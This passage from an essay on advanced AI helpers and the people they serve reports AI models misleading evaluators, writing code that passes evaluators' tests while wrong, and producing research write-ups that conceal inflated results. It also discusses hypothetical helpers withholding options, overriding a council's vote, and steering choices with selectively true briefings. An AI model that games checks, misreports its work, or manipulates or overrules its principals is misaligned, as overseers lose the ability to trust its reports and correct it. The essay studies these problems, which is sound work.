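| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Each question had two possible answers, so evaluators guessing at random would have been wrong half the time. Those in the first row were wrong more often than that. The model they evaluated had learned to invent evidence or select only the evidence that supported its answer. The other model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

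Asking more evaluators would not have solved the problem. Their verdicts on programs correlated at 0.49 with the truth but at 0.63 with each other. If their mistakes had been independent, two evaluators' verdicts would have correlated at only about 0.24 (0.49 squared). So the evaluators were making many of the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not have corrected.

These models are now very old, and companies no longer rely so heavily on ratings. Sharma and colleagues describe how training has come to include material based on written principles. They tested a more recent model that Anthropic had trained to rank helpful, honest and harmless answers higher, using it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. So the model didn't favour disempowering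 answers, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them either.

AI systems also now do work that nobody could check in ten minutes, and a busy principal may read only the system's report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI compared such reports with the work behind them. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new way of training language models, then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After adjusting for how slowly Sol's method ran, Epoch credited it with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

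The models' write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had rerun almost identical experiments, which lets a useless method look good by luck. For example, if a method does nothing and its score varies by chance around 50 with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

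Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, and the evidence comes from only one research task. But they note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, so a principal could have confirmed every sentence and still been misled. Epoch's researchers found the problem by examining the experiments and the models' reasoning, and concluded that a person would have to check all such research carefully.

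### Which mistakes would grow

In most of these studies, the helper was not superhuman at the task. The programmers knew their projects better than the AI did, and the models that discussed people's quarrels knew only what one side had told them. Even in November 2026, none of the six models tested on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch's standard for employees. But in some kinds of work, models are catching up with people or have already passed them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

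The programmers' mistake about time is the easiest to correct, because a randomized trial, like the comparison of two hundred towns, needs only a result that people can measure. But it is hard to find people willing to work without the help. METR's programmers were already refusing to give up AI for half their tasks, and towns that had relied on a superhuman helper for years might be even less willing to give it up. Researchers could still compare one helper with another, but both might share a fault that researchers could detect only by comparison with a town that had neither.

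A helper doesn't need to understand more than people do to flatter them, since even one that knows nothing can tell them they are right. Companies can measure flattery by comparing the helper's verdicts with those of people who have no stake in the matter, as Cheng and colleagues did, and then train the helper to flatter less. This works if the outsiders can tell whether the praise is deserved. Forum readers can judge someone who kept a friend waiting out of spite, but they could not tell whether a superhuman helper's praise for the councillors' questions about the second flood plan was flattery.

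People also rate help before they know how it turned out. If a company asked them again a month later, it would learn about many of the messages they regretted sending, but few of their false beliefs, because people don't know which of their beliefs are false. A superhuman helper could probably give people false beliefs that their friends wouldn't recognise as false either.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had little time, and a company today could give its evaluators longer. The researchers knew the right answers because other people had worked them out without a time limit. They also found that a model trained on whether its answers were actually correct misled people far less. That training requires someone to know the right answers, and with a superhuman helper, nobody may know them, however much time they have. Proof checking and debate are attempts to manage without known answers.

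Some of the faults in the models' research reports would be easy to prevent. Epoch could require a helper to run every method the same number of times and report all the results, and a clerk could enforce this without understanding the research. But only someone who knows the field can recognise that a method is not new, and the more a helper knows beyond what its principal knows, the more it can leave out unnoticed. The council could insist on seeing every simulation of the river that its helper had run, including those that went badly, but it would still not know which simulations the helper had chosen not to run.

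## When does help from a better-informed helper become paternalism?

A helper that sees its principals misjudge its work may be tempted to stop leaving decisions to them. Suppose the helper knows that the second flood plan is better than the wall, but expects the councillors to vote for the wall. It could advise them against the wall, refuse to build it, withhold some of their options, or ignore the vote. On the moral version of the judging requirement, helping people who can't judge the help may be wrong even when it works, most obviously because it is paternalistic.

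Suppose also that the council represents everyone the river could flood. If it did not represent a village downstream, the helper might overrule the council to protect the villagers. People could object to that too, but it would not be paternalism towards the council.

### Interfering with people and deciding for them

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggests that someone acts paternalistically towards another person, by doing or omitting something, if three conditions hold:

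1. It interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good.

Seana Shiffrin proposed a different account in 2000, which Groll (2018) quotes and discusses in *Paternalism and Rights*. On her account, someone acts paternalistically when he substitutes his own judgment or action for another person's, on a matter that is legitimately hers to control, because he thinks he would handle it better. He need not be trying to benefit her. Suppose the council gives money to a school in a poorer town, and the helper quietly sends it to a different school where more children will learn to read. The helper isn't doing this for the council's good, so it doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition. Shiffrin would still count it as paternalism, because the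 council was entitled to decide where the money went.

Advice is the easiest of the four acts to defend. A helper that tells the councillors the second plan is safer, but leaves them free to vote for the wall, has neither interfered with them nor decided for them. Even a council that always took the advice might have good reason to. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) imagine a man who leaves most of his investment decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, because he would rather spend his time on other things. They see nothing to criticise in this. They worry more about someone who defers to a machine on weighty moral choices and can only repeat its reasons. Advice can still be disrespectful. George Tsai argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that even offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic, for example if the adviser doubts that she can work something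 out and so steps in before she has had a chance to think.

Declining to help is harder to classify. Groll describes Fatima, who is losing her hearing at loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings. Her only way to tonight's concert is her friend Rob's car, so he hides his keys to keep her from going. She has no right to the car, so it is doubtful that he has interfered with her liberty. Many people would still call this paternalistic, and Shiffrin can explain why. Rob has substituted his judgment about Fatima's hearing for hers. If he just didn't want to help deafen a friend, he would be deciding about his own conduct, not hers. The helper might likewise refuse to build the wall because it doesn't want to do poor work. But if nobody else can build one, its refusal determines what happens to the town, whatever its motive.

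Suppose the helper also knows of a third plan, a set of pumps that would cost a tenth as much as the wall but only cut the yearly chance of a serious flood to 3%. It expects the councillors to choose the pumps to save money and regret it later, so it never mentions the pumps. Dworkin counts withholding information as interference when the person has a right to it. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* covers any interference with a person's decision-making, whether or not the person has a right to the information. Because the councillors don't know what the helper is doing, they have neither refused nor given consent, and the absence of consent is enough to meet Dworkin's second condition.

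However, the helper can't mention everything. It may have found a million ways to manage the river, and the councillors have one evening to choose. It saves them time by leaving out plans they would reject at once. But they would also see a short list if it left out the pumps to stop them from choosing that option, and then it would be making their decision for them.

The last act is the clearest case. If the council votes for the wall and the helper carries out the second plan instead, for the council's own good, the helper is being paternalistic on both accounts.

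### The unsafe bridge

Some paternalism may be justified. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody may force an adult to do something merely for his own good. But he allowed a passer-by to seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, since the man "does not desire to fall into the river". In Dworkin's version, the passer-by can't warn the man, who speaks only Japanese. If the man already knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross anyway, the passer-by must let him.

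Joel Feinberg turned this into a general rule, now known as soft paternalism. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person doing it when that conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when the state has to step in temporarily to find out whether it is. Someone who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe is not voluntarily risking his life. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which allows overruling people who are competent and know what they are doing.

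Soft paternalism seems modest, but it could permit a great deal if the person interfering were superhuman:

1. A helper may stop someone whose choice is not adequately informed, at least until she is informed.
2. Her choice is not adequately informed if she lacks facts that might change it.
3. A superhuman helper nearly always knows such facts.
4. It often can't get her to understand them.
5. So it may stop her from making nearly any choice, for as long as it likes.

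Suppose a woman is about to accept a job in another city. Her helper can predict that she will quarrel with her manager, that the damp will worsen her asthma and that she will lose touch with her sister. She knows none of this, and perhaps nobody could teach her enough about her own psychology for her to see why the quarrel is coming. The passer-by at the bridge could eventually find an interpreter for the man who speaks only Japanese, but people with a superhuman helper might never be able to understand its warnings.

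The second premise requires too much. The man at the bridge needs to know that it will collapse, but not why the metal is weak. The woman can be told that she will probably fall out with her manager and still decide to go. The councillors know enough about the second plan if they know how it would affect the river, the park and the town's budget. This answer fails only for options whose effects people could not grasp at all, such as acquiring a new sense.

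Mill also allowed interference only when the harm was certain. When there was only a risk, he thought that only the person himself could judge whether it was worth running, and that others should do no more than warn him. A 2% yearly chance of a serious flood is a risk, so Mill would have let the helper warn the council but not overrule it. This limit protects people less as prediction improves. If the helper could tell that the river would flood on the ninth of March, Mill's rule might let it act when there was no time to warn anyone.

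A warning is also no use to someone who doesn't believe it, and the councillors may reasonably doubt the helper's claim that the second plan is safer. If the helper may treat their doubt as ignorance, it can interfere whenever they disagree. But they aren't ignorant in the way the man at the bridge is, because they have heard the claim and know they can't check it. That is most of what they need to decide whether to rely on it.

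### Could the gifted restrict the average?

Daniel Wikler considered a similar argument about people in *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the term of its time for people with mild intellectual disabilities. People of average intelligence often restrict the rights of people with these disabilities to sign contracts or marry, in order to protect them. Wikler asked why highly gifted people couldn't restrict the rights of people of average intelligence on the same grounds.

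If competence is relative, and people of average intelligence may make decisions for intellectually disabled people because they are more intelligent, it is hard to see why gifted people may not do the same for average people. Wikler proposed instead that competence is a threshold. An ordinary task requires a certain amount of ability, and having more makes little difference. Most adults understand a lease well enough to sign one, and a genius is no more entitled to sign one than they are. If competence works like this, a superhuman helper's intelligence doesn't make anyone else incompetent.

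But the threshold depends on how difficult life is. In a later chapter, excerpted in the blog post *Future Incompetence*, Wikler observes that people with mild disabilities may not seem dull on certain farms but become so when they move to the city, because the majority arranges society to suit itself. He then asks whether people with enhanced minds could rightfully take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humane intentions, and answers, "In a word: yes." *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* contains a reply that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent ones for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict normal ones. This protects normal people only if they still count as competent, however complicated enhanced people make the world.

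A superhuman helper would have some control over whether the councillors stay above the threshold. It could keep them there by writing the town's contracts in plain language and choosing defences they could manage. Or it could make them incompetent by letting the town's affairs become too intricate for anyone else to follow, and then take over because of that incompetence.

Even without such changes, the helper might offer choices with far greater stakes than any the councillors had faced. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, asks whether the standard of competence should rise with the risk. Doctors often use a rising standard, so a patient judged competent to refuse an aspirin might not be judged competent to refuse a life-saving operation. If the standard rises without limit, some of a superhuman helper's proposals may be so important that no human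 is competent to refuse them.

Nobody would then be competent to accept them either. Den Hartogh agrees with Mark Wicclair that someone who is not competent to make a choice can't authorise either accepting or refusing. So a helper that dismissed the council's refusals as incompetent could not treat the council's approval as consent.

A fixed threshold would avoid this, but den Hartogh doubts that anyone can say where it should be. If we put it at the point where we have more reason to trust a person's judgment of her own interests than ours, nearly everyone might fall below it when the helper is superhuman. If a person need only be able to tell the options apart and choose between them, the councillors would pass easily, but so would many people with dementia whose families now stop them from cooking or spending their savings.

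Den Hartogh would instead weigh together the harm a choice would do, the person's abilities, how much the choice reflects her lasting values, and how much overruling her would intrude on her life. Suppose that letting the council run its own town is worth as much as preventing one serious flood. Over thirty years, the town could expect 0.6 serious floods with the wall and 0.15 with the second plan. The second plan would prevent 0.45 of a flood on average, so the vote for the wall should stand. But if each flood did three times as much damage, the second plan would prevent the equivalent of 1.35 of the original floods, and the vote should not stand, even though the councillors are just as competent. On this view, people's authority over their own lives becomes less secure as a helper becomes able to do more for them.

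### A clue or a decision

Patients may refuse treatment even though their doctors know more than they do. Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, points out that this right can't rest on a belief that adults choose best for themselves, because the right matters mainly when medical experts think a patient is choosing badly. She also argues that if poor judgment about diet can justify coercing a child, it is hard to see why it can't justify coercing an adult whose judgment is no better. Anyone who defends adults' authority over their own choices therefore needs a reason that doesn't depend on how well adults judge.

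Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, offers part of an answer by distinguishing two ways of taking someone's will into account. Suppose a woman refuses to let a surgeon amputate her leg. The surgeon might treat her refusal as evidence of what is good for her. The refusal suggests that she would hate living without the leg, and forcing her would be traumatic, so on balance he decides not to operate. In Groll's terms, her will is at most substantively decisive, because it determines his decision only by outweighing the other considerations. Another surgeon might stop because it is her leg and she has said no. Her will is then structurally decisive, meaning that it settles the matter instead of being weighed against her other interests.

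Neither surgeon operates, but they would act differently if a drug could erase the patient's trauma and a test showed that she would soon be happy without the leg. The first surgeon would then have reason to amputate, but the second would still need her permission. Den Hartogh, following Groll, considers the first surgeon paternalistic even while he does what she wants, because he doesn't recognise her authority to decide.

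The robot in the off-switch game resembles the first surgeon, because it treats a person's decision only as evidence. If her decision had authority of its own, the robot would have to follow it however often she had been wrong. A man may paint his front door an ugly green even if everyone else on the street has better taste, and the council could vote for the wall even if it had misjudged every plan for a decade. Authority matters most when someone is wrong, because people usually accept an obviously good decision without it.

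Groll mentions two kinds of reason why a poor judge should have such authority. One is that it protects or promotes people's important interests, such as their interest in doing well, since they may do better when they run their own lives. That may be true among humans, but a superhuman helper could make it false, and people might then lose the authority. The other is that people have the authority because they are rational adults who can set their own ends. Feinberg similarly wrote that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". A helper's intelligence would not weaken this second kind of authority, because knowing more about someone's life doesn't make it yours. But a critic who thinks that only well-being matters will see no reason to let people ruin their lives just because those lives are theirs.

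Groll argues that hard paternalism always violates a competent adult's rights, but may sometimes be justified anyway. This is reasonable between friends, who can argue afterwards about whether Rob should have hidden the keys. It would be riskier to let a superhuman helper judge when the stakes were high enough to override the council, since the council might then keep its authority only over decisions that hardly mattered.

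### Tied to the mast

People could set some of the exceptions themselves by agreeing in advance to let a helper act without asking, or even overrule them. Groll argues that people in close relationships often give each other limited authority to look after one another, and that students authorise a professor to make them hand in drafts they would rather not write. By asking the helper to protect the town, the council has likewise authorised it to clear a blocked drain without a vote, but the helper would need more explicit consent to overrule a refusal.

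In his article *Paternalism* (1972), Dworkin recounts how Ulysses, knowing that the Sirens' song would enchant him, had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. Dworkin thought the crew were on fairly safe ground in refusing to untie him, since Ulysses had wanted to guard against exactly this change of mind. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar agreements, called Ulysses contracts, in which they ask their doctors to treat them during a future manic episode even if they object at the time.

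Suppose the council worries that it will panic in a storm. It could tell the helper to open the gates upstream whenever the river rises above four metres, whatever the councillors say at the time. The councillors understand this instruction, anyone can read the gauge, and the council can cancel the arrangement on a dry day.

An instruction to ignore the council's votes whenever they are mistaken would be very different. The helper alone would decide which votes were mistaken, and it would presumably judge a vote mistaken whenever it disagreed, so the votes would never change what it did.

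The councillors would also lack Ulysses' reason for trusting the earlier decision. He could think clearly before he heard the Sirens but not while he was listening to them. The councillors understand the second plan no better when they sign the contract than when they later object to it, and by then they may have learned that it would kill the trees in the park. They might still have good evidence that the helper is usually right, but they could act on that evidence by taking its advice each time, which would leave them able to stop.

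A contract councillors could never cancel would face a further objection. Mill thought people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all their later freedom. A permanent contract could also bind future councillors, who would not have consented to it.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about matters within their own lives, and to attend to their long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. This is close to Shiffrin's account, on which it matters whose decision something is. But when a legal activity would endanger only the user, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Her decision then counts for a great deal but does not settle the matter,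 which is more like den Hartogh's view, on which her will is weighed, than Groll's, on which it is structurally decisive. The constitution also accepts people's reliance on Claude when they would endorse it on reflection, so informed preferences matter too.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its values, which also include care. Within boundaries that OpenAI sets, and subject to human oversight, its models should serve what people value and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. If an instruction is only a signal, the models would treat it much as the first surgeon treats a refusal, and a model with a clearer signal would have less reason to follow it. Faithfulness to intent can also be read in a way closer to Groll's view, since councillors who have heard the objections and still vote for the wall clearly intend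 to have a wall. Today's models seldom have better evidence of what people value than what people tell them, so they would usually act the same way under either reading. A superhuman helper might have much better evidence, and whether it built the wall could then depend on which reading its developers had trained it to follow.

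## When does a helper's influence become manipulation?

A helper that always carried out a council's votes could still decide how the council voted by choosing what to tell the councillors beforehand. Nearly everyone would call this manipulation if the helper lied, but the case is harder to classify if everything it said was true.

### Manipulating people with true statements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they describe it as bypassing a person's reasoning, tricking her, or pressuring her.

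If we take "bypasses" literally, only methods like hypnosis and subliminal advertising count as manipulation, and a helper that just talked to the councillors would never manipulate them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation more broadly, as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. A truthful helper could do this. Suppose the councillors give too much weight to the first number they hear. If the helper opens with the second plan's 0.5% for that reason and doesn't tell them why, it is manipulating them. But manipulation isn't always covert. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides nothing, and people commonly call nagging manipulative.

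Trickery accounts cover more than lies. The philosopher Robert Noggle wrote in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A person falls short if she believes something false, or if she dwells on something that matters less to her choice. A helper could therefore trick the councillors by talking for an hour about a family who drowned in 1953 and for a minute about the trees in the park. Philosophers disagree about whether the standard is the manipulator's own ideals or the correct ones. If it is the manipulator's own, a superhuman helper that sincerely thought the trees were irrelevant could leave them out without manipulating anyone.

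Pressure doesn't require falsehood either. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor has made clear she will be upset if he doesn't. A helper that also ran the town's hospital could put far more pressure on the councillors just by truthfully telling them that it would work less hard for them if they chose the wall.

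Noggle proposed in 2025 that trickery and pressure both work by causing a mistake. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief, emotion or focus, and pressure gets her to act against her better judgment. This account doesn't obviously fit the patient, who may reasonably think his doctor's goodwill is worth taking a pill for.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Telling a chatbot to stick to the truth limits what it can get people to believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for or against the theory. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When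 it had to use only accurate claims, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model, when required to be accurate, wouldn't argue for the theory at all. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. About 6% of its claims for the theories were still false, so this was not a perfect test of a truthful helper. But Costello and colleagues think the model was also paltering, or using true statements to mislead. For instance, someone could make a false story about a government secretly experimenting on its citizens look likely by listing every real case and mentioning nothing else.

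Most of these theories were false, so the facts mainly supported one side. Political questions are more like the choice between the flood plans, because several answers have true and relevant points in their favor. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds. The study compared eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was only told to be as persuasive as it could.

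They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. Overall, 81% were accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive usually made it less accurate:

| Change to the model | Persuasion (percentage points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicted which would persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
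| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |

When the March 2025 version was asked to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model and methods was estimated to move opinions by 15.9 points while making about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness seemed to depend on the number of claims, and a model that has to produce 22 in a short chat may run out of good ones. If so, a superhuman helper with an endless supply of relevant truths could be just as persuasive without saying anything false.

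Chatbots can already be more persuasive than experts in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, but the models still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people were given a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to charity. Compared with a control group, they gave 21p more when a model persuaded them and 7p more when professional fundraisers did.

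The models' advantage came from how much they wrote. A model's average reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed a model down and made it write short replies, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. Readers could hardly tell good information from bad. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with readers' sense that the other side had made things up.

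These effects fade, and they don't always appear. Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but donations did not differ between people who had an AI adviser, a human adviser or none. The fundraising model had instructions to raise money, and an adviser without such instructions may have less effect on what people give.

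Giving today's models information about their listener also makes them only slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, it added less than half a point on average. A superhuman helper might persuade people very differently, by choosing the fifty words that would change a particular councillor's mind.

### Three briefings

Imagine that the councillors give their helper ten minutes to brief them before they vote. They can choose the wall, the second plan, or the cheap but less effective pumps. The helper has prepared three briefings, all of them true:

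- The flood briefing opens with the number of serious floods the town can expect over thirty years, which is 0.9 with the pumps, 0.6 with the wall and 0.15 with the second plan.
- The control briefing opens with the fact that the town's engineer can check and repair the wall, whereas nobody in the town can check the second plan.
- The money briefing opens with the new school that the council could afford if it bought the pumps.

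The helper can foresee that the flood briefing will lead to a vote for the second plan, the control briefing to a vote for the wall, and the money briefing to a vote for the pumps. If it says nothing, they will also choose the pumps. We could then argue that advice from such a helper is always steering:

1. A helper with enough foresight knows how the council will vote after anything it might say, and after silence.
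2. It has to say something or stay silent.
3. So it can't avoid choosing how the council votes.
4. Choosing someone's decision by choosing what she hears is steering her.
5. So the helper steers the council whatever it does, even if it never says anything false.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a subtle, deliberate influence that gets people to choose better while leaving them free to choose. Defenders of nudges point out that no way of presenting a choice is neutral. A surgeon has to tell patients either that 90% survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose the operation when they hear about survival. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level. Some defenders conclude that choosing the presentation deliberately isn't manipulative.

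The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't help bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose. Likewise, the helper can't avoid influencing the vote, but this doesn't entitle it to choose whichever briefing gets the result it wants.

Jones, though, could have stood still and left any bumping to the motion of the train. A helper that foresees everything can't influence anyone by accident. It could choose one of the three briefings at random, but then the random choice would determine the vote, and the councillors would have no more control than before. The helper would also have decided which briefings to choose from.

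However, even a helper that can predict the councillors' vote can steer it only if they are undecided or could easily change their minds. That will often be true of people facing options they have never thought about. But if the councillors wanted the school so badly that they would choose the pumps after any briefing, the helper could predict their vote perfectly and have no power over it.

### Intentions, reasons and disclosure

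A doctor who warns a patient about a drug's side effects may foresee that he will refuse the drug, but that isn't why she warns him. Similarly, the helper could give the flood briefing because the council had asked about floods, not because it wanted the second plan. The two motives would lead to different actions if the helper learned overnight that the flood briefing would now lead to a vote for the wall. A helper that was answering the council's question would still give the briefing, while one that wanted the second plan would look for a different one. But the councillors hear only one briefing, so they can't tell which motive the helper had.

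The absence of a bad intention doesn't rule out manipulation either. A program that tests different versions of a website and keeps those that sell most could end up with methods we would call manipulative in a person, although nobody intended them. The philosopher Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether a method of influence shows people the reasons they have. On this view, a helper could manipulate the councillors without wanting them to vote a particular way.

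Perhaps influence is legitimate when it works by giving people a better grasp of their reasons. This rules out paltering and exploiting people's tendency to anchor on the first number they hear. But it doesn't settle which briefing to give, since the councillors would learn something true and relevant from each. The helper could combine all three, and if the councillors took everything in, the order might stop mattering. If it still mattered, their reasons would not settle the question, and there might be no vote that a good briefing ought to produce. But the helper has only ten minutes and must leave most things out. To choose what to include, it has to judge whether floods, control or money matters most, which is what the council is meeting to decide.

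Many people also think influence is legitimate if it would still work after the helper fully disclosed it. Suppose the helper told the councillors, "If I had begun with the money, you would probably have chosen the pumps." They would presumably ask to hear about the money before voting. The trick with the first number would also be less likely to work if the helper announced it. But nagging still works when it is disclosed, and so can flattery, which swayed people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments even when they knew it came from an AI. The helper must also choose how to word the disclosure, and it may foresee that three truthful wordings would lead to three different votes.

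Even so, disclosure is the most useful of these replies, because it lets the councillors act on the problem. No human adviser could tell them so reliably that their vote depended on which fact they heard first. Once they knew, they could postpone the vote, hear all three briefings on different days, or ask the townspeople. If further disclosures stopped changing the vote, the councillors would have good evidence that the vote was their own, assuming the helper was honest about what it foresaw.

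### Histories without the helper

We could also ask how the councillors would have voted if they had never had a superhuman helper. Vladimir Nesov proposes something like this in *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*. He argues that a superintelligence can predict or carry out people's decisions without taking them away, since the physical world already does as much. He compares a person to a computer program. Whoever runs the program has to follow its code, and if they change a step, they are running a different program.

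Unlike a program, a person can become almost anyone, depending on what happens to her. Nesov therefore imagines all her possible life histories. Her decisions in any one history depend on its events, but the whole collection depends only on her. He sets aside the histories in which something rewrites her mind and keeps, for example, those that contain no superintelligent AI and no "supercompetent swindlers". Her decisions in the remaining histories, taken together, show what she would legitimately decide. She would also settle which histories count and how to combine them, mostly through decisions she makes within them.

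He concludes that a superintelligence can't help her reach these decisions. If it influenced a history from outside, that history would no longer count, so she has to work things out "the hard way". She might ask for such help within some histories, but it would not be available in others. The superintelligence could still carry out whatever she decided.

Suppose the helper imagines ten thousand histories in which the councillors argue about the river for months without its help, and in nine thousand they prefer the wall to the pumps. A briefing that led them to buy the pumps would then have led them to a decision they would seldom have reached on their own. But the second plan would appear in none of these histories, because only the helper could have thought of it. To include the plan, the helper would have to describe it to the imagined councillors, which would again mean choosing a briefing.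 We can use the proposal to learn how much the councillors care about floods and repairs, but it is much less useful for options that only a superhuman helper could invent. The councillors would also have to take the helper's word for what happened in the histories.

Nesov's argument might also seem to rule out ordinary human advice. If a superintelligence's help makes a decision less mine, it is unclear why a friend's help doesn't. Nesov can answer that the histories contain friends, and that talking to them is part of how people make up their minds. But he needs a reason to exclude only the superhuman adviser. The gap in foresight isn't enough, because parents can often predict exactly how a four-year-old will react, and we don't think this makes all their advice illegitimate. If the reason is that some influences replace a person's thinking, then superhuman advice that doesn't do this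 should be allowed. Pointing out an error in the council's arithmetic, for example, surely wouldn't replace anyone's thinking.

The best defence of the exclusion is the practical one that nobody may be able to tell which superhuman influences are harmless, in which case it would be safer to exclude them all. This is a good reason to be careful with superhuman advice, but it doesn't show that such advice can never help people decide for themselves.

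### Changing what people want

The councillors in the three-briefings case have fairly stable values, and the helper only affects how they apply them. Over many years, a helper could change the values too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should respect. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice would end up content, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

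In their model, a person's state of mind at time *t*, θ_*t*, determines how she scores what the helper does. One natural goal for the helper is to maximise the total of the scores she gives at each moment:

*U* = Σ *R*_θ*t*(*s*_*t*, *a*_*t*, *s*_*t*+1)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the helper's action, and *R* is the score. Suppose the helper can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate them now and score them −100, but seeing them would turn him into someone who scores them +100 each time. After three rounds the total is +100, so the helper does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

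The mathematics can't tell us whether this is manipulation. If we replace the conspiracy theories with violin lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, the same numbers describe a good education. Carroll and colleagues also note that retelling such a story can make the influence seem desirable. They compare eight goals for a helper and find a fault in each:

| Whose preferences the helper tries to satisfy | Main problem |
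|---|---|
| The person's, as they are at each moment | The helper gains by making them easier to satisfy |
| Those she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she starts with | The helper may stop her from changing her mind, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Those she would have developed without the helper | The helper can't help her to improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
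| Hers at each moment, provided the helper doesn't affect how they develop | The helper can often do little or nothing |
| Hers at the next moment only | The helper is less capable, and may still feed her clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| All those she could come to have | The helper can often do nothing |

The last goal is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a helper to act only if every version of the person that could come about would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the helper had done nothing. In symbols, with EU_θ for the total score that version θ expects to give:

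EU_θ(helper acts) ≥ EU_θ(helper does nothing), for every θ

This would protect Bob, because he currently objects to the conspiracy theories, but it would also forbid the violin lessons if the child hated them enough.

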